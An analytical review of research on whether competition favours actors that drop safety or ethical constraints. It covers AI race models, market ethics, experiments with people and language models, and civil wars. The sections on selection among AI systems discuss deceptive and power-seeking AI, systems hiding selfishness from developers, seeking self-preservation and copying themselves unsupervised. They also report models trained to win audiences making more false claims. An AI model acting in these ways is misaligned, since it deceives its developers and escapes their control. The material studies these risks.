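With five companies in each race, the unsafe policy spreads until the probability reaches 94 percent, because it is more likely that at least one company is unsafe and takes the prize. The middle column includes only the companies' earnings. If it also included harm to the public, safety would become preferable at a probability below 33 percent.

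The 78 percent threshold is far above the 22 percent at which Elm lost its advantage. One reason is that an unsafe company always finishes ahead of a safe one in this model, whereas Elm won only 64 percent of the time. Another is that a safe company gets no prize even when its unsafe rival has an accident. If companies inherited the prize from a rival that had an accident, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 59 percent. A safe company that has already lost the prize has almost nothing left for an accident to destroy, which explains why Han and colleagues found that sharing the damage made little difference in short races.

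In a long race, earnings from each round matter more than a distant prize, and caution spreads more easily. Suppose that companies share 4 in each round, safety costs 1, and nobody ever discovers unsafe conduct. The always-safe policy spreads against the unsafe one when the probability of an accident is above 64 percent, and the conditional policy does so above 25 percent. The 25 percent threshold is too low because the formulas leave out the accidents that a conditional company risks once it starts copying an unsafe rival. Including them raises the threshold to 50 percent, which is also where safety becomes better for the companies as a group. A greater chance of discovery helps caution spread in long races but makes almost no difference in short ones.

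Every company in this model is equally likely to race every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) tested other arrangements. A regular grid, in which each company competes with its four neighbours, gave nearly the same results. Unsafe conduct became much less common in networks where a few companies compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Frontier developers mostly compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

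### Whether markets wear down ethics

In these models, a company either wins a race or loses it. In ordinary markets, several sellers share the customers, and economists disagree about how competition affects ethics in those markets.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that people blame greed for misconduct and overlook the role of competition. The paper's examples include child labour, corruption and the manipulation of company earnings. When unethical conduct cuts costs, competition lowers prices and reduces the incomes of business owners, who then become less willing to pay the extra cost of behaving ethically. This is adaptation, since an owner who once refused to hire children may start doing so. Shleifer added that competition might improve ethics in the long run, because it promotes growth, and richer people are willing to pay more to behave well.

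In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) identified conditions under which more intense competition has no effect on how ethically a company behaves, which they call the irrelevance result. Suppose customers would pay \$1 a month more for a chatbot without certain safeguards. Ash, a chatbot developer, can keep the safeguards and charge \$1 less without losing customers. Its owner believes the safeguards prevent \$2 of harm per customer. Keeping them lowers Ash's monthly profit per customer from \$10 to \$9, or from \$3 to \$2 if competition is more intense. Either way, the owner gives up \$1 to prevent \$2 of harm, and so keeps the safeguards.

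In general, a company chooses the level of ethics, $a$, at which

$$\alpha W'(a) = c'(a) + \varphi'(a)$$

Here $W$ is the benefit to society from each unit sold, and $\alpha$ is the weight the owner gives it relative to profit. The cost of making a unit is $c$, and $\varphi$ is the discount customers want for accepting more ethical conduct. This discount falls as $a$ rises if customers prefer such conduct. The primes denote the effect of a small increase in $a$. No term in the equation depends on how strong the competition is.

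Competition has two offsetting effects. It makes customers quicker to leave a company that is more ethical than they would like, but it also lowers the profit on each customer the company could win by cutting corners. These effects cancel exactly only if the company is free to change its prices, its owner cares about harm in proportion to sales, and the cost of being more ethical is also proportional to sales.

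Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. A company that gives its chatbot away can't offer a discount to make up for the safeguards. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when prices are fixed, competition pushes companies toward whichever conduct customers prefer, ethical or unethical. Similarly, in a race for a fixed prize, more competitors increase the temptation to cut corners, and nothing offsets this because first place is still worth as much. Delaying a release by twelve weeks also costs a company much more than it would if the cost depended only on how many customers it ended up with.

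A safety constraint also differs from the ethics in the model, where the owner would accept more harm for enough profit. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) noted in an earlier version of the paper that the result does not extend to standard preferences of people who judge actions by something other than their consequences.

Even where the conditions hold, a company has to cover its costs. If competition left Ash with only 50 cents per customer before the discount, it would lose 50 cents on each customer by keeping the safeguards. Dewatripont and Tirole found that very ethical companies in this position end up copying less ethical ones, and suggested protecting the very ethical companies from intense competition.

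Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, consider this a much more serious limitation than Dewatripont and Tirole do. They give an example with one virtuous company and one that cares only about profit, in a market where customers value ethical conduct to some extent. The virtuous company chooses an ethics level of 1.75 and the other chooses 1. Competition doesn't change these levels until the virtuous company only breaks even. As competition increases beyond that point, the virtuous company's ethics level falls to 1.57, then 1.34, then 1.11.

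Ponthière and Stevens describe this as less ethical suppliers replacing more ethical ones. In their example, though, the virtuous company survives by lowering its standards. It would have to leave the market only if it refused to go below 1.75. The same pressure can therefore make a company adapt if it is willing to compromise its ethics, and select against it if it is not.

The irrelevance result also assumes that buyers can tell how ethically each company behaves. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, assumed instead that buyers know only the industry's average conduct. With $n$ companies, an improvement by one raises the average by only $1/n$ as much, so that company pays the full cost but gets only a fraction of the reward. If buyers value ethical conduct, each company therefore behaves less ethically as the number of companies grows. If buyers prefer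 unethical conduct, each company behaves more ethically as the number grows, because it gains less from behaving unethically. This may apply to AI safety, because customers have trouble judging how safe a particular model is, and an accident at one company can damage the reputation of all.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks's 2023 argument concerns selection among the AI systems themselves. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that it relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, some kinds must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three because there are many different systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones.

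Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when creatures are related or return each other's favours. Hendrycks doubts that those circumstances will apply to AI systems far more capable than people. He expects companies and governments to adopt whatever systems best help them beat their rivals, and expects those systems to be "deceptive" and "power-seeking" and to "follow weak moral constraints".

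Selection among AI systems and selection among developers need not go together. A company with no rivals could still breed selfish AI by always copying the version that scored highest on a badly chosen test. Elm could drive Ash out of business by skipping safety work and still sell increasingly obedient systems because its customers want them. The two processes are connected because competition affects which systems developers choose to copy.

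Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. But so does dog breeding, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people have kept aggressive dogs from breeding. Lewontin's conditions do not specify what does the selecting. In Boudry and Friederich's view, Hendrycks uses this broad definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that follow only when selection is blind. As long as people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and discard, the systems are closer to domesticated animals than to wild ones.

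AI development also differs from natural selection in that engineers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Developers can borrow ideas from one another too, much as bacteria exchange genes, so a careful company may be able to copy a rival's invention without copying its attitude to safety.

Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Breeders can also make mistakes when they don't understand how a trait arises. Boudry and Friederich mention crops that unexpectedly became poisonous, and acknowledge that developers understand modern AI systems much less well than engineers understand aircraft. They do not think this makes the selection blind, since people bred animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But they quote Darwin as saying that people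 can select only for traits they can see. If a system hid its selfishness, its developer could not easily breed it out.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already need to be somewhat selfish to hide its aims in this way, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce it, selfishness would have to build up over many generations of AI systems without developers noticing and stopping it. Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect that. Their reply is a fair answer to the claim that selection creates selfish AI, but it is less reassuring if selfishness has another source. Some researchers expect AI systems to seek self-preservation because it is useful for almost any goal, an argument that Boudry and Friederich set aside.

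They agree with Hendrycks that if people lost control of the copying, competition among AI systems for money and computing power could favour the selfish and the dominant. Systems that could reproduce without supervision would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. Even then, selection might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their own development, though not necessarily in people's interests.

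While people control which AI systems are copied, the outcome depends on what those people want. Boudry and Friederich expect customers, regulators and courts to make companies select for safety, even in a competitive market. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies select for whatever helps them win. If companies like Elm replace companies like Ash, people will still choose which AI systems to copy, but the people choosing will care less about safety.

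## Experiments: people and language models in simulated races

Theorists can work out what happens if competitors calculate their best move, imitate each other or never change strategy, but they can't tell from the equations whether people behave in any of these ways. Several research groups have therefore put people, and more recently language models, into simulated races. Experimenters can set the consequences of taking a shortcut and decide who has to leave the race, which nobody can do with real AI companies.

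### A race for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned an AI race into an online game. (Han also helped build the evolutionary race model described earlier.) They paired participants as rival companies and gave them these rules.

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5.
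2. Each round also pays a little. Two Safe players get 1 unit each and two Unsafe players get 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there is a 20 percent chance that it ends, so the average length is nine rounds and nobody knows which will be the last.
4. Whoever has gone further wins 100 units, worth £2. Players who tie get half each.
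5. The winner, or both players in a tie, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The probability is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser faces no such risk.

A winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine, with a maximum of 60 percent, would therefore lose everything 40 percent of the time. Players who never change their choice can expect to earn the following amounts:

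| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe player, against a Safe one | Safe player, against an Unsafe one | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the best reply to a rival who always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe is to do the same. The 60 and 90 percent groups are in much the same position as Fudenberg and Koh's firms in the middle range of hazards, where both pacing and racing can last.

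Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and their taste for risk would affect how often they played Unsafe. Both predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. The researchers later added the 10 percent group, who chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That group may have differed in other ways, since 67 of its 97 members came from South Africa, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent group. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference was not statistically significant.

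The findings in the paper's title come from a search for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the simpler regressions, a rival's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 70 percent. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

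The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Four of the main regressions included a participant's position in the race, and position had a significant effect in only one of them. In that regression, each step of lead reduced the chance of playing Unsafe only after two Safe choices, for example from 50 percent to about 43 percent. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the same regression shows a slight tendency in the opposite direction. The effect of position is hard to measure partly because players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include many of the least careful people.

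### Why the winners had taken more risks

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that winners had tended to play Unsafe more often than losers. This follows from the rules of the game, so it isn't direct support for the claim that cautious competitors lose. A player who has chosen Unsafe $n$ times in nine rounds has gone $9 + n/2$ steps, so whoever has the larger $n$ is ahead, and nothing else affects the result. A real developer can also win through better ideas, more chips or luck.

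The winner of the race can also expect to earn less than the loser. Suppose that the maximum risk is 90 percent and one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies the rival. After nine rounds, the copier is half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units for certain, while the winner can expect only 11.8. The copier chose Unsafe in every round but the first and avoided the risk by losing. AI developers don't have this protection, since a company in second place that skips its tests can still have an accident.

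Fernández Domingos and Han used an evolutionary model with four policies to interpret their results. Three of these were already in Han's earlier model: the copier's policy, always playing Safe, and always playing Unsafe. The fourth starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival, as many participants seemed to do. Against a rival who always plays Safe, that one Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race it brings only a ninth of the maximum risk, so even at the 90 percent risk level the player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. Always playing Safe is therefore never stable in this model.

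When the model's players readily copy whoever earns more, they nearly always play Unsafe at 10 and 60 percent and nearly always play Safe at 90 percent. Real participants changed their behaviour far less. The model matches them best when its players hardly respond to earnings. In the best-fitting version, a player who meets someone earning 50 units more adopts the other's policy only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the choice were random. With this much randomness, a good fit is weak evidence that people were following the four policies.

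### Behaviour with and without a rival

Everyone in the race experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, compared people with and without competition. They asked research teams around the world to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then ran 45 of the designs at the same time, with 18,123 participants, and randomly assigned each person to a design and to a version with or without competition.

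The designs varied. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and received 10 pence for each. In the competitive version, those who reported more than another participant got an extra 70 pence. Researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another design, participants spent time moving sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the best of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

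On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour in both groups follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. Excluding four designs in which more people dropped out of one version than the other reduced the effect to about 0.065.

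The effect also depended heavily on the design. Even after Huber and colleagues allowed for chance, the effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect. If those differences follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment picked at random from the 45 could easily have found anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 to a beneficial one of 0.31. This variation is a reason not to rely heavily on any one laboratory game, including the AI race.

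Behaving badly helped people to win in 26 of the designs, including the one with puzzles, but not in the other 19, such as the one with the charity. Honesty made winning harder only in the first group, so the claim about AI developers implies that competition should do more damage there. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups, although they warn that they had too few designs to detect one reliably.

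### When the lowest earner has to leave

These experiments measure adaptation, because they compare how similar people behave under different conditions. To measure selection, an experiment has to make some participants lose their place. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) did this with 336 students in California in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, which they believe is the first experiment of its kind.

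Students competed in groups of four for a prize of 100 units. In every round, each student also received 100 units, invested some and kept the rest. Each student's share of the prize equaled their share of the total investment. After each round, there was a 10 percent chance that a newcomer would replace one student. The student who left was that round's lowest earner in half of the 24 sessions and someone the computer picked at random in the other half. Students received money for the last round before each replacement, so those who stayed longer had more chances to earn.

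If all four students care only about their own earnings, each invests 18.75 units and ends the round with 106.25. A student who wants to avoid last place should invest more. If one student invests 25 while the others stay at 18.75, that student ends with 105.8 and each of the others with 104.3. But investing too much puts a student in last place. If three students invest 25 and the fourth invests 60, the fourth wins by far the largest share of the prize but ends with 84.4 units, while the others end with 93.5 each.

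With $n$ competitors and a prize of $V$, investing $V(n-1)/n^2$ maximises earnings, while investing $V/n$ is best for survival. A student who invests $V/n$, here 25, never earns less than the average of the other three, whatever the others invest.

In theory, selection should intensify the contest by raising investment from 18.75 under random replacement to 25. In the experiment, students who faced random replacement invested more than those who faced selection. From the fourth replacement period onward, they invested 27.7 on average, well above the predicted 18.75, while students who faced selection invested 25.0. Duffy and colleagues left out the first three periods because most of the original students would still have been playing. With those periods included, the averages were 27.5 and 25.4, and the difference was not statistically significant. Selection also made investments much less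 erratic and raised average earnings from 96.6 to 99.9 units a round.

Selection seems to have contributed more to this than adaptation. Newcomers played similarly in both kinds of session, so knowing that the lowest earner would leave did not noticeably change how people started. Under selection, the students who went on to survive at least two replacements were on average 11 units from the best level for survival in their first two rounds, while the others were 19 away. Duffy and colleagues conclude that the contest mainly kept people who already played well. The survivors also adapted somewhat, moving closer to 25 over time, while students who survived random replacement did not.

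This complicates the idea that selection favours whoever holds back least. The students had no safety constraint to drop, but they had to decide how much to sacrifice to win, and selection worked against those who sacrificed too much. Selection still left them competing harder than was good for the group, since all four would have earned more at 18.75.

How far this applies to AI depends on how soon competitors are hurt by their own excesses. A student who overspent was worse off in the same round, but a developer that skips safety work saves time and money immediately, and any resulting accident may happen years later or hurt someone else.

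It also matters whether only the best result is rewarded or only the worst is punished. Wild gambles can spread in Dekel and Scotchmer's winner-take-all contests, but when only the lowest earner has to leave, a competitor who gambles risks being the one eliminated. AI developers face both pressures. They have to keep raising enough money to continue, which favours steady results, but steady results may not be enough if the first developer to reach some capability will take nearly everything.

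### From participants to companies

In the race game, the setback from choosing Unsafe fell only on the participant who chose it, so choosing Safe was prudence rather than a safety constraint. Some of the 45 designs come closer to testing such a constraint, because cheating for a bonus is wrong and not just risky. But they tested how people respond to competition, not who survives it. Duffy's students could lose their places but had no moral rule to break. None of these experiments directly tests whether selection removes people who refuse to drop a moral constraint.

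The sums were also tiny. A setback cost a couple of pounds, and the race took up only part of a 20-minute session. Larger stakes could make developers either more or less willing to take shortcuts, since they might win billions but also risk bankruptcy or prosecution. The size of an effect in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its size in an industry.

Companies also make decisions differently from the participants, who each had two minutes to choose and could not talk to the other player. An AI developer has a board, lawyers and safety staff who may disagree for months, and it can negotiate with its rivals or invite an outside evaluator to inspect its work. These differences could make a company more careful than a lone participant, or spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels answerable for the result.

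Random assignment lets an experimenter separate the effect of competition from the effect of the kind of people who compete, but it also rules out selective entry, which may have shaped who runs the frontier developers.

Small experiments are better for testing general claims about how competition works than for predicting what a particular company will do. Participants with only £2 at stake often took a shortcut after a rival did, and their willingness to gamble did not explain this. Races can apparently become less safe without especially reckless people or an enormous prize. Duffy's result is a counterexample to the claim that repeatedly removing the losers makes a contest more extreme.

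### Language models in the same race

Language models can play thousands of races cheaply, so researchers sometimes use them in place of people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave seven models the same two-player race that people had played. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close at 54 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17 percent) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) chose it less often. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it more often, between 73 and 83 percent of the time.

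Although the averages were similar, people varied widely in how they played, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. Claude Opus 5 responded strongly to private harm, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90. Among people, the two higher-risk groups had behaved almost identically to each other.

Before interpreting such results, Pham and colleagues used 685 questions to test whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time and always gave the correct payoff for a single round, but it calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent of the time. It worked out the current state of the race from the record of play only 37 percent of the time and correctly updated that state after another round only 22 percent of the time, so a model like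 this can produce a plausible series of moves without tracking who is ahead.

Qwen was not one of the seven models in the main comparison, and those models may have followed the race much better, but the audit is a good reason to check whether they did. In a further test with Qwen, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told several different stories about the same game. Some of the stories changed how the model played when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe, although the rules and payoffs were identical.

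Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers described a company's executive as having one of six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the lowest to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Such a simulation may mostly reflect the character its designer wrote into it.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. Many of the theoretical models predict that more competitors will mean less safety. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent throughout. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer, so these races don't isolate the effect of the number of competitors.

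### Training models to win an audience

In the race game, language models play the role of companies. They can also be the products that companies compete to sell, and the worry then is that competition will change them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media.

For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning message. A second version of the method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, and on average it was slightly better at winning the audience over. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content.

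These results are from the second version. A model that learned nothing would win 50 percent of its contests against its untrained self.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, then 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, then 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
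| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, then 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, then 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stick to the facts. Some were small, such as a social media post that raised the death toll of a bombing from the 78 in the news report to 80. El and Zou also found more populist language in the election messages and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts.

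The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose false posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of the total. More than 95 percent of its posts still passed the check. Llama's posts became more popular and less often false. In sales, Qwen made more false claims but gained almost no customers. Success and dishonesty often rose together in this experiment, but not always.

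Most of the evidence comes from language models judging one another, but El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), which is very close to the simulated figure. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but it does not show that the false claims persuaded people, because participants were choosing what they would rather buy.

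It is also unclear how much of the change was due to competition. The two messages in each contest came from the same model, and the training favoured whatever the audience liked. A company with no rivals could train a chatbot on its customers' preferences in the same way and might get the same false claims. Competition would matter if it made companies use such training more or check the results less, but the experiment varied neither.

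### Strategy games with companies and governments

Some games give up experimental control to include more of the real situation. Over several hours, participants in Intelligence Rising play the leaders of the United States, China and large technology companies competing to develop transformative AI. They can negotiate, spy on one another, pass regulations and go to war. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

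A race generally developed between the companies. Their players stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority inside the company. The simpler experiments could not detect this kind of adaptation because their participants had nobody to reassure. If real companies behave the same way, their public statements will make them look more careful than they are.

Players found it hard to cooperate, and usually managed it only when a government nationalised the companies or formed a partnership with them. Even when they had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they had trouble trusting one another, and deception was common. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved some coordination between rivals.

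The evidence is informal, since it comes from an independent interviewer asking the three senior facilitators what they remembered. They described what usually or often happened but didn't count how many times. There was no version of the game without a race to compare it with. One purpose of Intelligence Rising is to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, so its rules contain its designers' ideas about how a race would go. The games are more useful for suggesting what might happen than for estimating how likely it is.

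Teams in Intelligence Rising often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and companies usually lined up behind their own governments. The losing side then often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. This can't happen in the laboratory race, where the player in front collects the prize unless there is a setback. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games left them much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. A developer gains less from cutting corners to arrive first if its rivals would rather fight than accept second place.

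## Revolutions and civil wars: whether ruthless groups win

Rebels and revolutionaries risk far more than participants in an experiment, and the groups that lose often disappear. Many also face real moral choices, such as whether to kill civilians or imprison political rivals. Their history is therefore a more direct test of whether competition eliminates groups that restrain themselves. However, groups choose their own methods, and those choices may reflect how well they are already doing.

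### Extreme aims and extreme methods

People often call a group extreme without saying whether they mean its aims or its methods. A movement that wants to abolish private property has an extreme aim, but it drops a constraint only if it is willing to use methods such as bombing a market. Mahatma Gandhi sought a huge change, the end of British rule in India, but ruled out violence. An officer who wants only to replace the president may still massacre civilians to do it.

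Extreme aims and extreme methods are only loosely associated. Among rebels who fought for control of a government between 1970 and 2013, groups that wanted to change the state's ideology were nearly 22 percent more likely to use terrorism, defined as deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians. There was no clear evidence that their terrorism killed more people. Among rebels who fought over territory, those seeking full independence were no more likely to use terrorism than those seeking only autonomy. This may be because groups seeking independence need other countries to recognise their new state, so they have more to lose by outraging them.

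The success of a group with extreme aims is weak evidence that brutality helps groups win. The best-known argument that extremists have an advantage in civil wars is mostly about their beliefs rather than their use of brutality.

### How an extreme ideology can help

In *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars* (2017), the political scientist Barbara Walter asked why groups such as Islamic State (ISIS) and Jabhat al-Nusra had attracted more recruits and money than moderate rebels such as the Free Syrian Army. ISIS and Jabhat al-Nusra are Salafi jihadist groups, which fight for a state under a very strict version of Islamic law. Few Muslims share that aim, and in one survey 99 percent of Muslims in Lebanon had an unfavourable opinion of ISIS. Walter argues that rebel leaders can gain from adopting an extreme ideology even if they don't believe in it, and that moderate people can have practical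 reasons to support them.

The first advantage is in recruitment. Most people who want the rebels to win would rather let others do the fighting. A rebel group can pay its soldiers or punish those who stay home, but both use up resources. A religious group can promise rewards in the afterlife and threaten excommunication at almost no cost, which leaves more money for the war.

An extreme ideology also helps with loyalty. Leaders can't easily tell which volunteers will fight hard and which will desert or sell information to the enemy. Salafi jihadist groups required recruits to renounce friends and relatives who rejected the creed, and Jabhat al-Nusra sent them straight to the front line. Those terms gave half-hearted volunteers little reason to join. Recruits have the same doubts about their leaders, and a leader who lives by strict rules is more convincing than one who only promises to.

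In a country with a long history of corruption, people expect any group that takes power to enrich itself. An extremist rebel leader surrounded by true believers can more credibly promise to behave differently, because those followers may punish anyone who breaks the promise. The ideology may also come with its own laws and judges.

These advantages can build on one another. Committed fighters win early battles, and their success attracts people who care less about the ideology than about being on the winning side. Walter expects this to happen mainly where several groups compete for the same supporters, people know little about the groups' leaders, and the country has few limits on those in power. The Sunni rebels in Iraq and Syria fit this description. The Shia groups there were fewer, had stronger local roots, and moved less towards extremism.

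The argument combines all three processes. Leaders adapt by adopting a more extreme ideology to attract recruits, while moderate groups that run out of recruits lose through selection. Entry is also selective because the first volunteers are likely to be the most committed.

*Why Civil Wars are Fought By Extremists* (*Why Civil Wars are Fought By Extremists* (2020)) develops that last point in a model.

 

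People in the political middle tend to stay out of civil wars and leave the fighting to those at either end, because fighting is dangerous and they gain little from either side's victory. Voting takes much less effort, so political parties usually move towards the centre to win more votes. As an invented example, suppose political opinions run from 0 to 10, with a rebel group at 2 and its enemy at 8. Someone at 5 is equally far from both and gains nothing from either side's victory, whereas someone at 2 would be 6 points closer to the winner if the rebels won than if their enemy did. If people fight only when they would gain more than 3 points, everyone between 3.5 and 6.5 stays at home. Raising the threshold to 5 points keeps everyone between 2.5 and 7.5 at home, which makes the armies more extreme even though no moderate group has lost a battle and nobody has changed their mind.

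Krcmaric (2018), in *Article Review 95*, praised Walter's explanation of the benefits of extremism but questioned whether they amount to an advantage. Walter never defines "advantage", but seems to mean better recruits and more funding. Extremism also has drawbacks that could offset these benefits, including the American drone strikes that killed many leaders of ISIS and al-Qaeda. Krcmaric also wondered whether the argument applies to other kinds of extremism, since Walter's evidence comes from Salafi jihadists in wars since 2003.

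Walter lists several rival explanations for the success of extremist groups, including money from wealthy Gulf states and a willingness to use more brutal tactics. The second is closest to the claim about dropped constraints. Walter considers it plausible but does not test it.

Later events in Syria fit the idea that extremism helps a group early and hurts it later. ISIS lost the last of its territory there in 2019. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the successor to Jabhat al-Nusra, led the rebels who overthrew the government in December 2024. The group had adapted by breaking with al-Qaeda and trying to present itself as more moderate. Walter had attributed this rebranding partly to a wish to avoid American air strikes.

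### Whether terrorism helps rebels win

The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna tested methods more directly in *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) by comparing 104 rebel groups that fought in civil wars between 1989 and 2004. Fortna counted a group as terrorist if it waged a systematic campaign of indiscriminate violence against public civilian targets to influence a wider audience. This definition excludes the killing of suspected informers, which is too common in civil wars to distinguish one group from another.

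Wars involving terrorism lasted longer, and the groups that used it were generally less likely to achieve their political goals. Terrorism seemed to hurt a group's chances less against a democracy, but even then the groups that used it did not win.

The obvious objection is that weak groups may choose terrorism because they have no better option, and then lose because they are weak. Suppose there are 100 strong groups, which win 30 percent of the time, and 100 weak ones, which win 10 percent of the time, and that terrorism has no effect on either. If 20 of the strong groups and 60 of the weak ones use it, the results look like this:

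| | Groups using terrorism | Wins | Groups not using it | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| Weak | 60 | 6 | 40 | 4 |
| All | 80 | 12 (15%) | 120 | 28 (23%) |

Terrorism makes no difference to a group's chance of winning. It appears to reduce that chance from 23 to 15 percent, but the apparent effect disappears when groups of similar strength are compared.

Fortna therefore examined which groups used terrorism, and allowed for military strength and other factors that might affect both the use of terrorism and the outcome of the war. The evidence did not support the common belief that terrorism is a weapon of the weak. *Twisting Arms and Sending Messages*, however, treats terrorism as a way for rebels to pressure a stronger government. Rebels also have more reason to use it after losing battles, when they need to rally support, and a single measure of a group's strength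 could miss those losses. Fortna's results are good evidence that terrorism does not usually bring victory, but they leave more doubt about how much it harms a group's chances.

The longer wars matter for selection because a group that attacks civilians may make a settlement harder to reach and so survive longer, while reducing its chance of governing. Terrorism could then become more common among the groups still fighting without making those groups more likely to win.

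### Campaigns without weapons

Some movements with very ambitious aims avoid violence altogether. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) compared 323 major violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. In a later commentary, Stephan and Chenoweth (2009) added that when the government cracked down, nonviolent campaigns were six times as likely to succeed as violent ones.

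Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns succeed more often because far more people will join a protest than an armed rebellion. Nonviolent campaigns also more easily win foreign support and persuade soldiers and officials to change sides, whereas an armed campaign gives the government an excuse to use force. In terms of the earlier conditions, a movement that depends on willing supporters can lose more by driving them away with violence than it gains by frightening its enemies.

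The comparison also has a selection problem. People may take up arms where peaceful protest has already failed or where the government is especially brutal, so violent campaigns may face harder opponents. Protests that collapse early may never grow large enough to enter the data, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it is. Alexei Anisin, a political scientist, argued in 2020 that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns had included rioting and other unarmed violence. If so, the results are better evidence against armed rebellion than for complete restraint.

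Chenoweth's 2020 update, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, found that nonviolent and violent campaigns had both become less successful. Since 2010, fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and about 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded. Governments may have learned to deal with protests, but nonviolent campaigns still succeeded more often than violent ones.

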